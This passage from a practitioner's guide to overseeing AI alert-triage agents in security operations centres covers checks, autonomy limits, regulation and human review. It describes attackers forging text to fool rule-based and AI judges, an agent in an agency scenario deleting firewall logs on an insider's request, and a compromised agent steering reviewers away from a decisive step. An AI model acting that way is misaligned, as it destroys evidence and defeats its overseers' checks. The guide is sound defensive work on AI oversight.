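A fixed rule shares no model with the agent, which helps a lot against ordinary mistakes. Yang paired one of the Claude judges with 174 text-matching rules that alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. The rules caught 86 of the dangerous actions that panels of three judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. (If referring an action to a person counts as catching it, the figures are 31 and 21.) An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the panels, because the judges already caught the additional dangerous actions. So a team can't tell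 from a check's accuracy alone how much it will add to the checks already in place.

Yang tested the rules without an attacker trying to beat them, and on one set of unfamiliar cases the rules missed 52.9%. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) included an attacker. It studied software that tests a system for weaknesses and decides from the system's responses whether an attack worked. The attacker could forge that decision under a fixed rule by writing 2% of the response, about six characters. To fool eight AI judges, the attacker had to write a median of 50%. Adding the sentence "no password is returned to the client" set off the simplest rules in 88% of cases.

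An attacker could forge a check if it read data the attacker could write, and not otherwise. This rule correctly classified 13 of the 16 checks the researchers had set aside, and all 16 once they allowed the attacker to insert line breaks. Requiring either evidence from a channel the attacker couldn't write to or several signals at once cut the forgery rate from 97% to zero. It also cut the share of genuine findings confirmed from 100% to 18%, and the researchers recovered the rest by sending them to an analyst.

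These forgeries made harmless responses look like successful attacks, while an intruder facing a SOC wants an attack to look harmless. The judges were also small open models, but the principle still applies to the map. A rule that closes alerts when the browser name looks familiar relies on text the intruder chose. A rule that sends every new outside mail-forwarding address to a person relies instead on a record that the mail system writes and that an intruder with only the clerk's password can't edit. Falsely triggering the second rule creates extra work but doesn't hide an attack.

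### When many organisations share one product

The map should also name suppliers, because a product can fail for all its customers at once. CrowdStrike sells a sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a routine update to the Windows version to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops. In its preliminary account, CrowdStrike blamed a flaw in its content validator, the program meant to check such updates before release. About 99% of the sensors were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

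The crash caused a loss of service, but no attacker was behind it and the sensors did not label attacks as harmless. It is evidence that one faulty update can get past its maker's checks and reach millions of machines, but not that a triage agent has ever mislabelled the same attack for all its customers.

A faulty update that made the agent close alerts about one type of attack would be harder to spot than one that stopped computers from starting, because every customer's queue would still look normal. Comparing results with another organisation would not help if it used the same agent. Buying a second agent from another supplier might not either, since both suppliers may rent the same underlying model. A team should ask each supplier which model its product runs on and which threat feeds it reads, and should avoid updating the agent and whatever checks it on the same day.

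## Deciding what the agent may do on its own

A dependence map shows a team which wrong labels nobody would catch in time, so the team can decide what the agent may do without human approval.

### Five levels of authority

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0 analysts do everything by hand, and at Level 4 agents do most of the work while people audit them occasionally. That scale describes how closely people supervise. For a triage agent, a list of the things it can do is more useful, because the consequences of a mistake depend on the action. The table uses the invented payroll case, in which an intruder signed in as a clerk.

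| Authority | What the agent might do | If the agent is wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Read the clerk's calendar and sign-in log | Its report omits something | An analyst who opens the log |
| Suggest a label | Draft "benign, clerk is travelling" | An analyst may approve it | An analyst who checks |
| Close alerts | Close the sign-in alert | The attack continues | Perhaps nobody until payday |
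| Change detection rules | Switch off the rule that compares countries | Later intruders raise no alert | Perhaps nobody at all |
| Act on systems | Suspend the clerk's account | The clerk can't work | The clerk, the next morning |

Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for autonomy, A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the team's trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. If trust is complete (T = 1), autonomy is also complete, however risky the task. This makes the formula a poor guide for a SOC, where a team can trust an agent for months because nobody has found its mistakes.

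### Why closing an alert deserves as much caution as acting

People complain when an agent wrongly suspends their accounts, but a wrongly closed alert can go unnoticed because only the intruder knows about the attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports that victims found the first evidence of the attack themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations. In the other 48%, the victims' own checks failed to raise the alarm first, and they heard from outsiders (34%) or the attackers (14%). The figures don't show how many of these victims had closed an alert about the attack.

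The framework by Mohsin and colleagues gives agents more freedom to dismiss alerts than to respond to threats. At Level 2, an agent needs approval to isolate a critical server but can already dismiss alerts it considers false without approval. Mohsin and colleagues still want analysts to review the dismissed alerts, and they warn that removing people from the loop can leave wrong labels unnoticed.

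The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Closing an alert seems easy to reverse, since anyone can reopen it, but somebody first needs a reason to do so. A team should therefore also ask how long a mistake would probably go unnoticed.

Changing a detection rule is riskier still. Suppose the invented team's country rule raises 300 alerts a month. Switching it off would remove 3,600 alerts a year in one decision and leave no closed alerts for a reviewer to sample. The agent can propose such a change, but an engineer should approve it and give it an expiry date.

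### When the agent may close alerts unreviewed

A team should let the agent close a class of alerts without review only if:

chance that a closed alert is a threat × cost of a missed threat < cost of a review

Suppose a review costs the invented team $20 and a missed threat costs $200,000 on average. Letting the agent close alerts without review then saves money only if it misses fewer than one threat in 10,000 closures. It misses 2 threats in 9,753 closures, or about one in 4,900, so the expected loss per closure is $41, about twice the cost of a review. The agent therefore fails the test overall.

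Individual alert types may still pass. The table applies the rule to the month's trial. The last column shows how long the agent would take to close about 30,000 alerts without a miss, which is enough for the team to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in 10,000.

| Alert type (invented figures) | Closed in the month | Threats missed | Expected loss per closure | Months without a miss needed |
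|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email | 4,912 | 0 | None seen | 6 |
| Malware on a laptop or server | 2,436 | 0 | None seen | 12 |
| Unusual sign-in | 1,969 | 2 | $203 | Fails |
| Changed cloud settings | 436 | 0 | None seen | 69 |
| All alerts | 9,753 | 2 | $41 | Fails |

Unusual sign-ins do not qualify for automatic closure. Reviewing all 1,969 of those closures would cost about $39,000 a month, roughly a tenth of the $400,000 cost of the two misses. Email looks promising, but the team would have to wait six months for an answer. It can get one sooner by replaying old attacks. If at most one in 10,000 closures may be a real threat, the agent can miss only about 1.8% of malicious emails. Catching all of about 170 past phishing attacks would show that it met this standard, provided the old attacks resembled current ones.

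The cost of a miss also varies. If a separate program blocks most malware whatever the agent decides, a missed malware alert might cost $10,000 on average. The limit is then one missed threat in 500 closures, and the 2,436 closures without a miss are already enough to show that the agent meets it. A miss involving an administrator's account might cost $2 million, so the agent would have to miss fewer than one threat in 100,000 closures. No team of this size could demonstrate that in a reasonable time, so a person should always review alerts involving administrators' accounts.

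The rule assumes that a review catches every threat. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a false benign label overturned it only 54% of the time. At that rate, reviewing one of the invented agent's closures costs $20 and saves about $22. If reviewers caught fewer than about 49% of the threats, reviewing every closure would lose money. For sign-ins, where each closure carries a $203 loss, improving the reviews is the better answer.

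The team should define each class by facts that the agent can't alter, such as which detection rule raised the alert and whose account it concerns. The team should not use the agent's confidence, because an agent that has misread the evidence may be very confident. The numbers also depend on attackers not knowing which alerts go unread. An intruder who found out could choose methods that raise only those alerts, so the team should keep the list confidential and continue sampling the alerts the agent closes.

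### What the security agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most cautious official advice on these questions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 30 April 2026.

The agencies say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out most SOC work, because security logs are sensitive even if the agent only reads them. But the advice covers agents of every kind, and its example scenarios involve jobs such as procurement and customer support. A SOC could reasonably read it as permission to start with alerts where missing a threat would do little harm.

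The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. This conflicts with Level 3 of the framework by Mohsin and colleagues, where analysts step in periodically or when the AI reports that it is uncertain. The agents in ALERT-BENCH often took an empty search as reassurance, and an agent reassured in this way will not report that it is uncertain.

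The agencies recommend starting with little autonomy, adding more as evaluations support it, and taking it back after failures. They also advise against giving agents write access to logs. In one of their invented scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A triage agent has to record its labels, so the SOC should store the agent's notes separately from the original logs and let it add notes without editing or deleting anything. If the agent asks to delete a log, a person should review the request first.

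The guidance contains sound engineering principles, but it gives no error rates and does not compare agents with human analysts. Research gives it some support. Ndichu and colleagues conclude from their review that the evidence does not yet justify fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. They mean that nobody has shown such decisions to be safe, which does not establish that people make better ones.

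### The case for more autonomy

Sellers and some security teams answer that waiting for a person is dangerous too, because attackers move quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they broke into to a second, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Respondents to Prophet Security's survey said an alert waits nearly an hour on average before anyone picks it up. If both figures are roughly right, the typical intruder has reached a second computer before an analyst opens the alert.

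Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a Mandiant figure on criminals who break in and then hand their access to another group. The median time before that handoff fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A triage agent would probably be too slow to prevent a 22-second handoff, so this is weak evidence for removing approvals. But it does mean that a minor-looking break-in can become serious almost at once, so analysts can't safely leave low-priority alerts until later.

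Attackers move fast, which is a good reason to let an agent contain threats on its own but not to let it close alerts, since closing an alert doesn't stop an attacker. Suppose the invented team lets its agent disconnect a laptop or sign a user out for 30 minutes whenever it labels an alert malicious, while an analyst investigates. The agent raises 247 alarms a month, of which 199 are false. If each false alarm costs $150 in lost work, together they cost about $30,000 a month. The policy pays for itself if acting early saves an average of more than about $620 on each of the 48 real attacks, which seems likely when a missed attack costs $200,000.

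Letting the agent act on its own works only for actions that cause brief, small disruptions. An attacker could send forged alerts to make the agent lock out the whole staff, so software outside the agent should cap the number of disconnections per hour. Disconnecting a server can stop the business, so a person should approve it first. The agencies' advice also requires prior approval for high-impact actions.

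The second argument for letting the agent close alerts is that some would otherwise go unread. In the invented team, 50 of 10,000 alerts are real, so leaving an average alert unread has an expected loss of $1,000, compared with $41 for one that the agent has closed. The real gap is smaller because teams mostly skip alerts that are less likely to be threats, but only a very poor agent would be worse than no review at all. A team that can't review these alerts should let the agent close them and mark them "closed by agent, not reviewed", so that managers can still count them.

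The sellers have less evidence that their agents close alerts safely. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an October 2026 column, makes the case for Exaforce, which sells a SOC platform. It says successful teams first have analysts approve the AI's recommendations, then let it act alone within limits once it has a good record. One customer, Invisible Technologies, cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees. The column gives no figure for missed threats.

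Its example of a good investigation also shows why that figure matters. Exaforce traced suspicious activity on one of Invisible's cloud accounts to an internet address at a workspace that employees shared, and the team confirmed that the activity was harmless. But an intruder who had taken over a laptop there would have had the same address. An agent that closed such alerts based on the address alone would eventually dismiss a real intrusion.

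Attackers' speed is well documented, though by companies that sell faster responses. But there is little evidence that agents can close alerts safely. A SOC today therefore has a better case for letting an agent disconnect one laptop for half an hour than for letting it close unusual sign-in alerts that no analyst has read.

### Who answers for a wrong label

TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a column by an executive at Splunk, which sells a SIEM, argues that named leaders remain responsible for decisions an AI makes. This is usually the chief information security officer (CISO), who has to explain a failure to the board and to regulators. The argument is right, but it doesn't help a CISO find which decision went wrong. The agencies warn that when several agents contribute to a result, it can be hard to trace an error to one of them. They advise organisations to write down who owns the risk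 and who answers for mistakes.

In the payroll case, an analyst approved the false label without opening the log. A manager may have set a pace that left no time to open it, and an engineer had let the agent reuse its earlier report. Disciplining the analyst would leave the other two causes in place.

When the agent closes an alert on its own, no analyst sees it, so the person who allowed the agent to close that class of alerts should answer for the result. The team should keep a short record of each permission, with that person's name, the measured miss rate, the assumed costs and an expiry date. When the permission expires, that person has to review the miss rate and costs before renewing it.

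A supplier may also share the blame, for example if an update made the agent worse, but the contract decides how much of the loss it pays. Besides asking about accuracy, a buyer should ask:

- Can the agent show the evidence behind every label, including searches that found nothing?
- What does it do when a log source disappears, or when two pieces of evidence conflict?
- Can the customer set which actions need approval in software that the agent can't override?
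- Does each agent have its own identity and keys, and can it change its own permissions?
- Can the customer stop it in the middle of a task and go back to an earlier version?
- How soon will the supplier report a fault that caused wrong closures, and what will it pay for?

The first two questions draw on Help Net Security, which also suggests asking whether the system pauses or continues when data is missing. A buyer can test the answer during a trial by disconnecting a log source for an hour. If the agent still labels the affected alerts benign at the usual rate, it should not be allowed to close them.

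### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, override that output and stop the system. The article covers only high-risk systems, and a triage agent used solely for cybersecurity is probably not one.

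If such an agent counted as high-risk, it would most likely be as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or water supply. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says components used solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat this and give an example very close to a SOC tool, a system that monitors an energy grid's networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also lists that system as outside the high-risk category.

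The exemption may depend on what the agent can do. The Commission notes that the system in its example operates independently of the equipment that physically controls the grid. An agent that could shut down that equipment might no longer serve cybersecurity alone, so a utility should take legal advice before giving it that authority. The Act also treats some systems that monitor and evaluate employees as high-risk, which could include a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats. The guidelines are still a draft, and the EU changed the definition of a safety component two months after the Commission issued them.

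The European Union made that change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even where it does apply, it may do little about unchecked labels. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on suppliers, neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and will be hard to enforce. Bono's trial gives a practical reason for doubt, since many analysts accepted a false benign label even though they knew some labels were wrong.

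One duty in the Act does apply to ordinary SOC tools. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though since July 2026 the law has explicitly not required them to guarantee any particular level.

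## Designing analyst review that catches wrong labels

A team has to decide how many hours to spend checking an agent's labels, and on which alerts. If each review takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 of the invented team's alerts would take 1,667 hours a month, which is full-time work for about ten people. Checking the 247 alerts that the agent passes on would take 41 hours. Checking a random 2% of the 9,753 alerts it closes, or 195 alerts, would take another 33 hours.

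The team has the capacity to review that sample, but the sample has only a 2% chance of including any given missed threat. The agent misses two threats a month, so reviewers would come across one about every two years. Random review helps a team estimate the agent's error rate, but it catches almost none of the errors.

Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer should therefore compare the review hours each agent would need, as well as its error rates.

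### Choosing which closures to review

Reviewers protect more in the same hours if they focus on closed alerts where a missed threat is more likely or would do more harm. In the invented team's trial, both missed threats were among the unusual sign-ins. The table compares several ways of choosing which closed alerts to review, assuming that 180 of the closed sign-in alerts came from a device the account had never used before.

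| Closures reviewed (invented figures) | Reviews a month | Hours | Chance of reviewing a given missed sign-in threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every closure | 9,753 | 1,626 | 100% |
| Every unusual sign-in | 1,969 | 328 | 100% |
| Random closures of any type | 195 | 33 | 2% |
| Random unusual sign-ins | 195 | 33 | 10% |
| Unusual sign-ins from a new device | 180 | 30 | 100%, if the intruder used a new device |

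The last row shows a disagreement between the agent and a fixed rule being sent for review. The rule treats a new device as suspicious, the agent called the alert benign, and a person decides which is right. This works well because rules and models tend to make different mistakes, as Yang's tests showed. But a rule that fires too often fills the review queue, and any single rule will miss some attacks. An intruder who controlled the payroll clerk's own laptop would not trigger this one, so the team needs several rules.

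Rare alert types deserve review because nobody knows how well the agent handles them. The AIDA system did well on ALERT-BENCH overall but missed every alert for one unusual kind of scanning. Reviewing rare alerts also takes little time, since there are few of them. Alerts on critical systems deserve review because a missed threat there can do enough harm to justify checking even when a threat is very unlikely.

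The team should also review alerts that the agent closed after its searches found nothing, since agents tend to treat an empty result as a sign that there is no threat. Software can pick these out from the search record without asking the agent how confident it is.

Some selected closures need less than ten minutes. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes four depths of review for cyber alerts on a submarine: log the alert without review, have a person check only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, have a person audit all of the reasoning, or send the alert to specialists on shore. For the payroll alert, the riskiest step is the claim that the clerk is travelling. If checking one step takes two minutes, 33 hours would cover about 975 closures. The agent must not choose the step, because a compromised agent could direct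 the reviewer to a harmless one.

### Judging the alert before seeing the label

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who judged a threat without help recognised it 83% of the time, but those who saw a label wrongly calling it benign recognised it only 54%. One remedy is to hide the label until the analyst has recorded a judgement.

The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click before they saw the suggestion.

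When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three designs that made them pause, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the pauses recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for adding some kind of pause than for having people judge first.

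Across all the questions, the pauses made no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56%, so people must have lost about as much accuracy on the good suggestions as they gained on the bad ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that such designs reduce over-reliance without improving people's judgement of when to rely on the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three such designs failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

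Experts sometimes give up a correct answer when an AI suggests a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an estimate that had been correct. The experts may have forgotten their first answers by then, so an analyst who wrote down a verdict a minute ago would perhaps be more likely to keep it.

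The label probably does harm by lowering the amount of evidence people ask for. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this with 290 people, who decided whether a set of words contained a given theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw its recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those working alone, and those who also saw an explanation accepted even weaker evidence. A group that could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as people with no AI. Accuracy was similar in every group, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

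People who knew more about the puzzles were no less affected in that experiment, but Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Seniority is therefore an unreliable safeguard. Having analysts judge an alert before they see its label looks worthwhile for a small set of high-risk closures, mainly because of the large gap in Bono's trial. But Bono did not test analysts who judged first and then saw the label, and some would surely change a right answer to a wrong one.

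### Showing the evidence or the agent's summary

Analysts also need information they can use to judge a label. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of support for people checking facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles. One group got the full article, another got the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third got an AI's explanation of the answer. Each group had 54 members of the public, and 30% of the extracted answers were wrong.

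The published averages include the time spent on each answer, and readers can use them to estimate how often people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | about 60% | about 2% |

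Participants worked fastest with the AI explanation but missed the most errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify the answer it was given, while participants believed a different AI was checking that answer. A triage agent's summary is similar, since the agent writes it to support a label it has already chosen. The retrieved paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts, but participants did best with the full text when an answer drew on several parts of the article. A reviewer can probably settle a familiar email alert from a few log lines, but needs the full logs for an intrusion that spans several accounts.

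Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They corrected 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer. With its explanation, they corrected 47.5%, still missing more than half, and also agreed more often when the AI was right. The explanation may have helped because an LSAT question includes everything needed to check it. A triage summary can leave out the decisive record, and an analyst can't discover that record by reading the summary more carefully.

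*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations of AI answers on two sets of product reviews and on LSAT questions, with about 100 people in each condition. Explanations made people no more accurate than showing them the AI's confidence did. In two of the three tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment in which explanations alone also raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers.

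Links are a weak safeguard if reviewers don't follow them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind a cited source. The review screen should therefore display the original log lines above the agent's summary. It should also make reopening an alert as easy as approving its closure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

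### Explanation styles, confidence scores and evidence for both sides

Few of these experiments used security alerts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* reports one that did, by Rajhans (2025), who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. A confidence bar showed the AI's estimate of how likely its verdict was to be correct, and a text rationale explained the verdict in two or three sentences. A counterfactual described what would have changed the verdict, such as the address not being on a threat list. The fourth style combined the confidence bar with a rationale that the analyst could open.

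| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Text rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar and optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The counterfactual and combined explanation styles did best, with no significant difference between them. But the experiment doesn't show whether any style helps analysts catch wrong labels. Rajhans did not report separate results for alerts the AI got wrong, and every participant saw some kind of explanation, so there is no baseline without one. The novices tended to trust the text rationales too much. A team choosing between these styles could reasonably prefer counterfactuals for high-risk alerts, because they give the reviewer a specific fact to check.

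*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) removes the recommended label. Its assistant learns which kinds of evidence helped in earlier investigations, selects the same kinds of evidence for a new alert, and shows how they count for and against each possible verdict. Thirteen people, nearly all new to intrusion detection, used it to classify network alerts. With only the assistant's selection, they got 86.5% right and took 142 seconds per alert, compared with 65.4% and 187 seconds with all the available data. When they could switch between the selection and all the data, accuracy was again 65.4%.

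The improvement was 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on harmless alerts that a classifier tends to mistake for attacks. On attacks that a classifier tends to miss, which matter most here, the number of participants who answered correctly rose only from 11 to 12 out of 13. The switching condition also always came last, so tiredness may explain part of that drop. Singh and colleagues did not include a version that recommended a label, so the study shows that well-chosen evidence helps beginners but does not test whether hiding the label helps.

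A confidence score might help if analysts knew what level should worry them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* gives a formula for that level:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed threat)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack. A study tested this threshold with two conventional detection models on a public set of network records. For one model, lowering the threshold from 50% to 1 in 11 cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

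These results come from a simulation with no analysts, and a planned study with 40 people has not yet been run. Raw confidence scores did badly because the researchers assumed that people who saw them would escalate only at 70% or more. The display with the 9% threshold was also meant to escalate uncertain alerts as a precaution. But it defined uncertain as a 45–55% chance of attack, and the threshold already escalated those alerts. The precaution therefore never changed a decision, and the whole gain came from moving the threshold.

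Still, a confidence score shown alone can be misleading. At the invented team's costs, the formula gives a threshold of about one in 10,000, so a label marked "99% benign" carries a risk 100 times higher than the threshold. Showing that risk next to the threshold would be more useful, provided the team has checked the agent's probabilities against its own alerts. Until then, measured miss rates for each alert type are a safer guide.

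### What friction costs

Designs that make analysts stop and think also slow them down. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who received only a recommendation took 28.9. If review slowed by the same proportion, the hypothetical team's 180 new-device reviews would take about 50 hours instead of 30.

People also dislike the effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce over-reliance most often frustrate people, and that too much interruption can lower performance. Analysts under time pressure will look for ways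 around a frustrating screen, such as typing a meaningless first verdict to reveal the label.

Friction can also make analysts reject good labels. In Bono's trial, analysts judging harmless emails alone called 35% of them malicious, compared with 14% when they saw a correct benign label. If those rates held for the 180 sign-ins, analysts who judged first would wrongly suspect about 63 a month instead of 25, and would have to spend time resolving them. A team should therefore require judging first only for the closures that its risk rules select. The team can also make checking more rewarding, which *Is That Clear?* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce over-reliance. Managers could start by counting a careful review as finished work, even when it confirms the label.

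### Periodic forced review

Conklin and colleagues' proposal, presented in September 2026, includes forced review, in which the system regularly makes a person examine some alerts that it would otherwise handle alone. The system also records every alert it hides so that someone can audit those decisions later. They intend this to keep the operator in practice, but they worry that their system could cause rubber-stamping because it handles more alerts by itself when the operator is busy.

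The proposal is untested, and copying it directly would not help a SOC much. If the invented team forced analysts to review 195 random closures a month, they would still see a missed threat only about once every two years, and would mostly learn to assume the agent is always right. Forced review also needs the team to plant some mislabeled alerts, so that careful checking sometimes finds an error.

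The submarine system estimates how busy the operator is from the vessel's depth, nearby contacts and other conditions, and shows fewer low-value alerts at busy times. A SOC could adjust its routine reviews in the same way. But it should not reduce high-risk reviews when many alerts are arriving because, as Conklin and colleagues warn, attackers may influence alert volume.

### Signs that review has become a formality

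If people approve everything without looking, the agent effectively has more authority than the team's settings give it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about AI agents at financial firms and recommends tracking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests can lead reviewers to approve by reflex long before anything visibly goes wrong.

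Approval time is the easiest sign to measure. If opening the sign-in log takes a minute and an analyst approves 50 closures in 25 minutes, the analyst can't have opened the log each time. Experienced analysts work quickly too, so the team should also record which evidence each reviewer opened before deciding, as Rajhans suggests.

A month without any reversed benign labels is harder to interpret, because even a careful reviewer of the invented agent's random closures would find nothing to reverse in most months. Planted errors can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, as long as software stops the false closures from taking effect. An analyst who overturned false benign labels at the 54% rate in Bono's trial would miss ten planted errors in a row less than once in 2,000 times, so ten straight misses would be strong evidence that review has failed.

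Copied text is a weaker sign of over-reliance than a report that adds none of the reviewer's own evidence or leaves out a doubt the agent had expressed. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused the agent's wording in 91% of closing reports but often still looked things up themselves.

Analysts may miss wrong labels partly because of how approval requests are designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents working on users' files, and user approval played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. An approval button in a SOC should describe its effect, such as "close this alert and treat the clerk as travelling in later alerts".

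Attackers may exploit tired reviewers too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it. A sudden rise in approval requests is therefore a reason to check what is producing them.

### One alert through a good review

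A reviewer needs to ask what this particular alert would look like if the label were wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. A set procedure also helps. Ndichu and colleagues report that in several SOC studies, explicit investigation steps made analysts more consistent and improved their results.

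In the invented payroll case, the agent labels the 2:10 a.m. sign-in benign because the clerk's calendar lists a trip. This time the combination of a new device and a payroll account triggers a fixed rule that holds the alert open for a person. An analyst picks it up at 2:40. The screen shows the sign-in record, the clerk's sign-ins for the past month and everything the account has done since 2:10. It doesn't show the agent's label or summary.

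The analyst first writes down what each explanation predicts. A travelling clerk would probably use her own laptop or phone and read her mail as usual. An intruder would probably use an unknown device and try to keep access or steal money. The log shows an unknown device and, at 2:30, a new rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address. The analyst labels the alert malicious and attaches the log records of both.

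The system then reveals the agent's label and the calendar entry. The entry could explain the country, but not the device or the forwarding rule. The analyst calls the clerk on the number in her personnel file, because an intruder who controls her account could answer a chat message. She is at home, so the analyst signs the account out, deletes the forwarding rule and resets the password. They also remove the agent's note that the clerk is travelling, so it can't affect the next alert.

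An analyst who judges an alert first can still change their mind after seeing the agent's evidence. If the log had shown the clerk's usual laptop and no odd activity afterwards, the analyst might have recorded "uncertain". The calendar entry would then have been a good reason to close the alert, perhaps after a quick check that the trip was still on.

Review also has to happen before an intruder can do damage. If the team had checked this closure the following afternoon, the intruder would already have changed the bank details of forty employees. High-risk alerts should stay open until someone has reviewed them, but a random sample used to measure the agent's accuracy can wait until the next day.

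## Training analysts to question labels and to work without them

Even a well-designed review screen depends on the analyst using it. An analyst who learns only to distrust the agent will throw out good labels along with bad ones, so training should teach analysts to tell them apart. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance in which people can distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

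### Scoring two kinds of mistake

A team can test whether analysts question the agent's labels by using 100 past alerts, 80 that the agent labelled correctly and 20 that it labelled wrongly. For each alert, the analyst sees the label and the evidence, then accepts or rejects the label.

| Invented analyst | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Score | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected |
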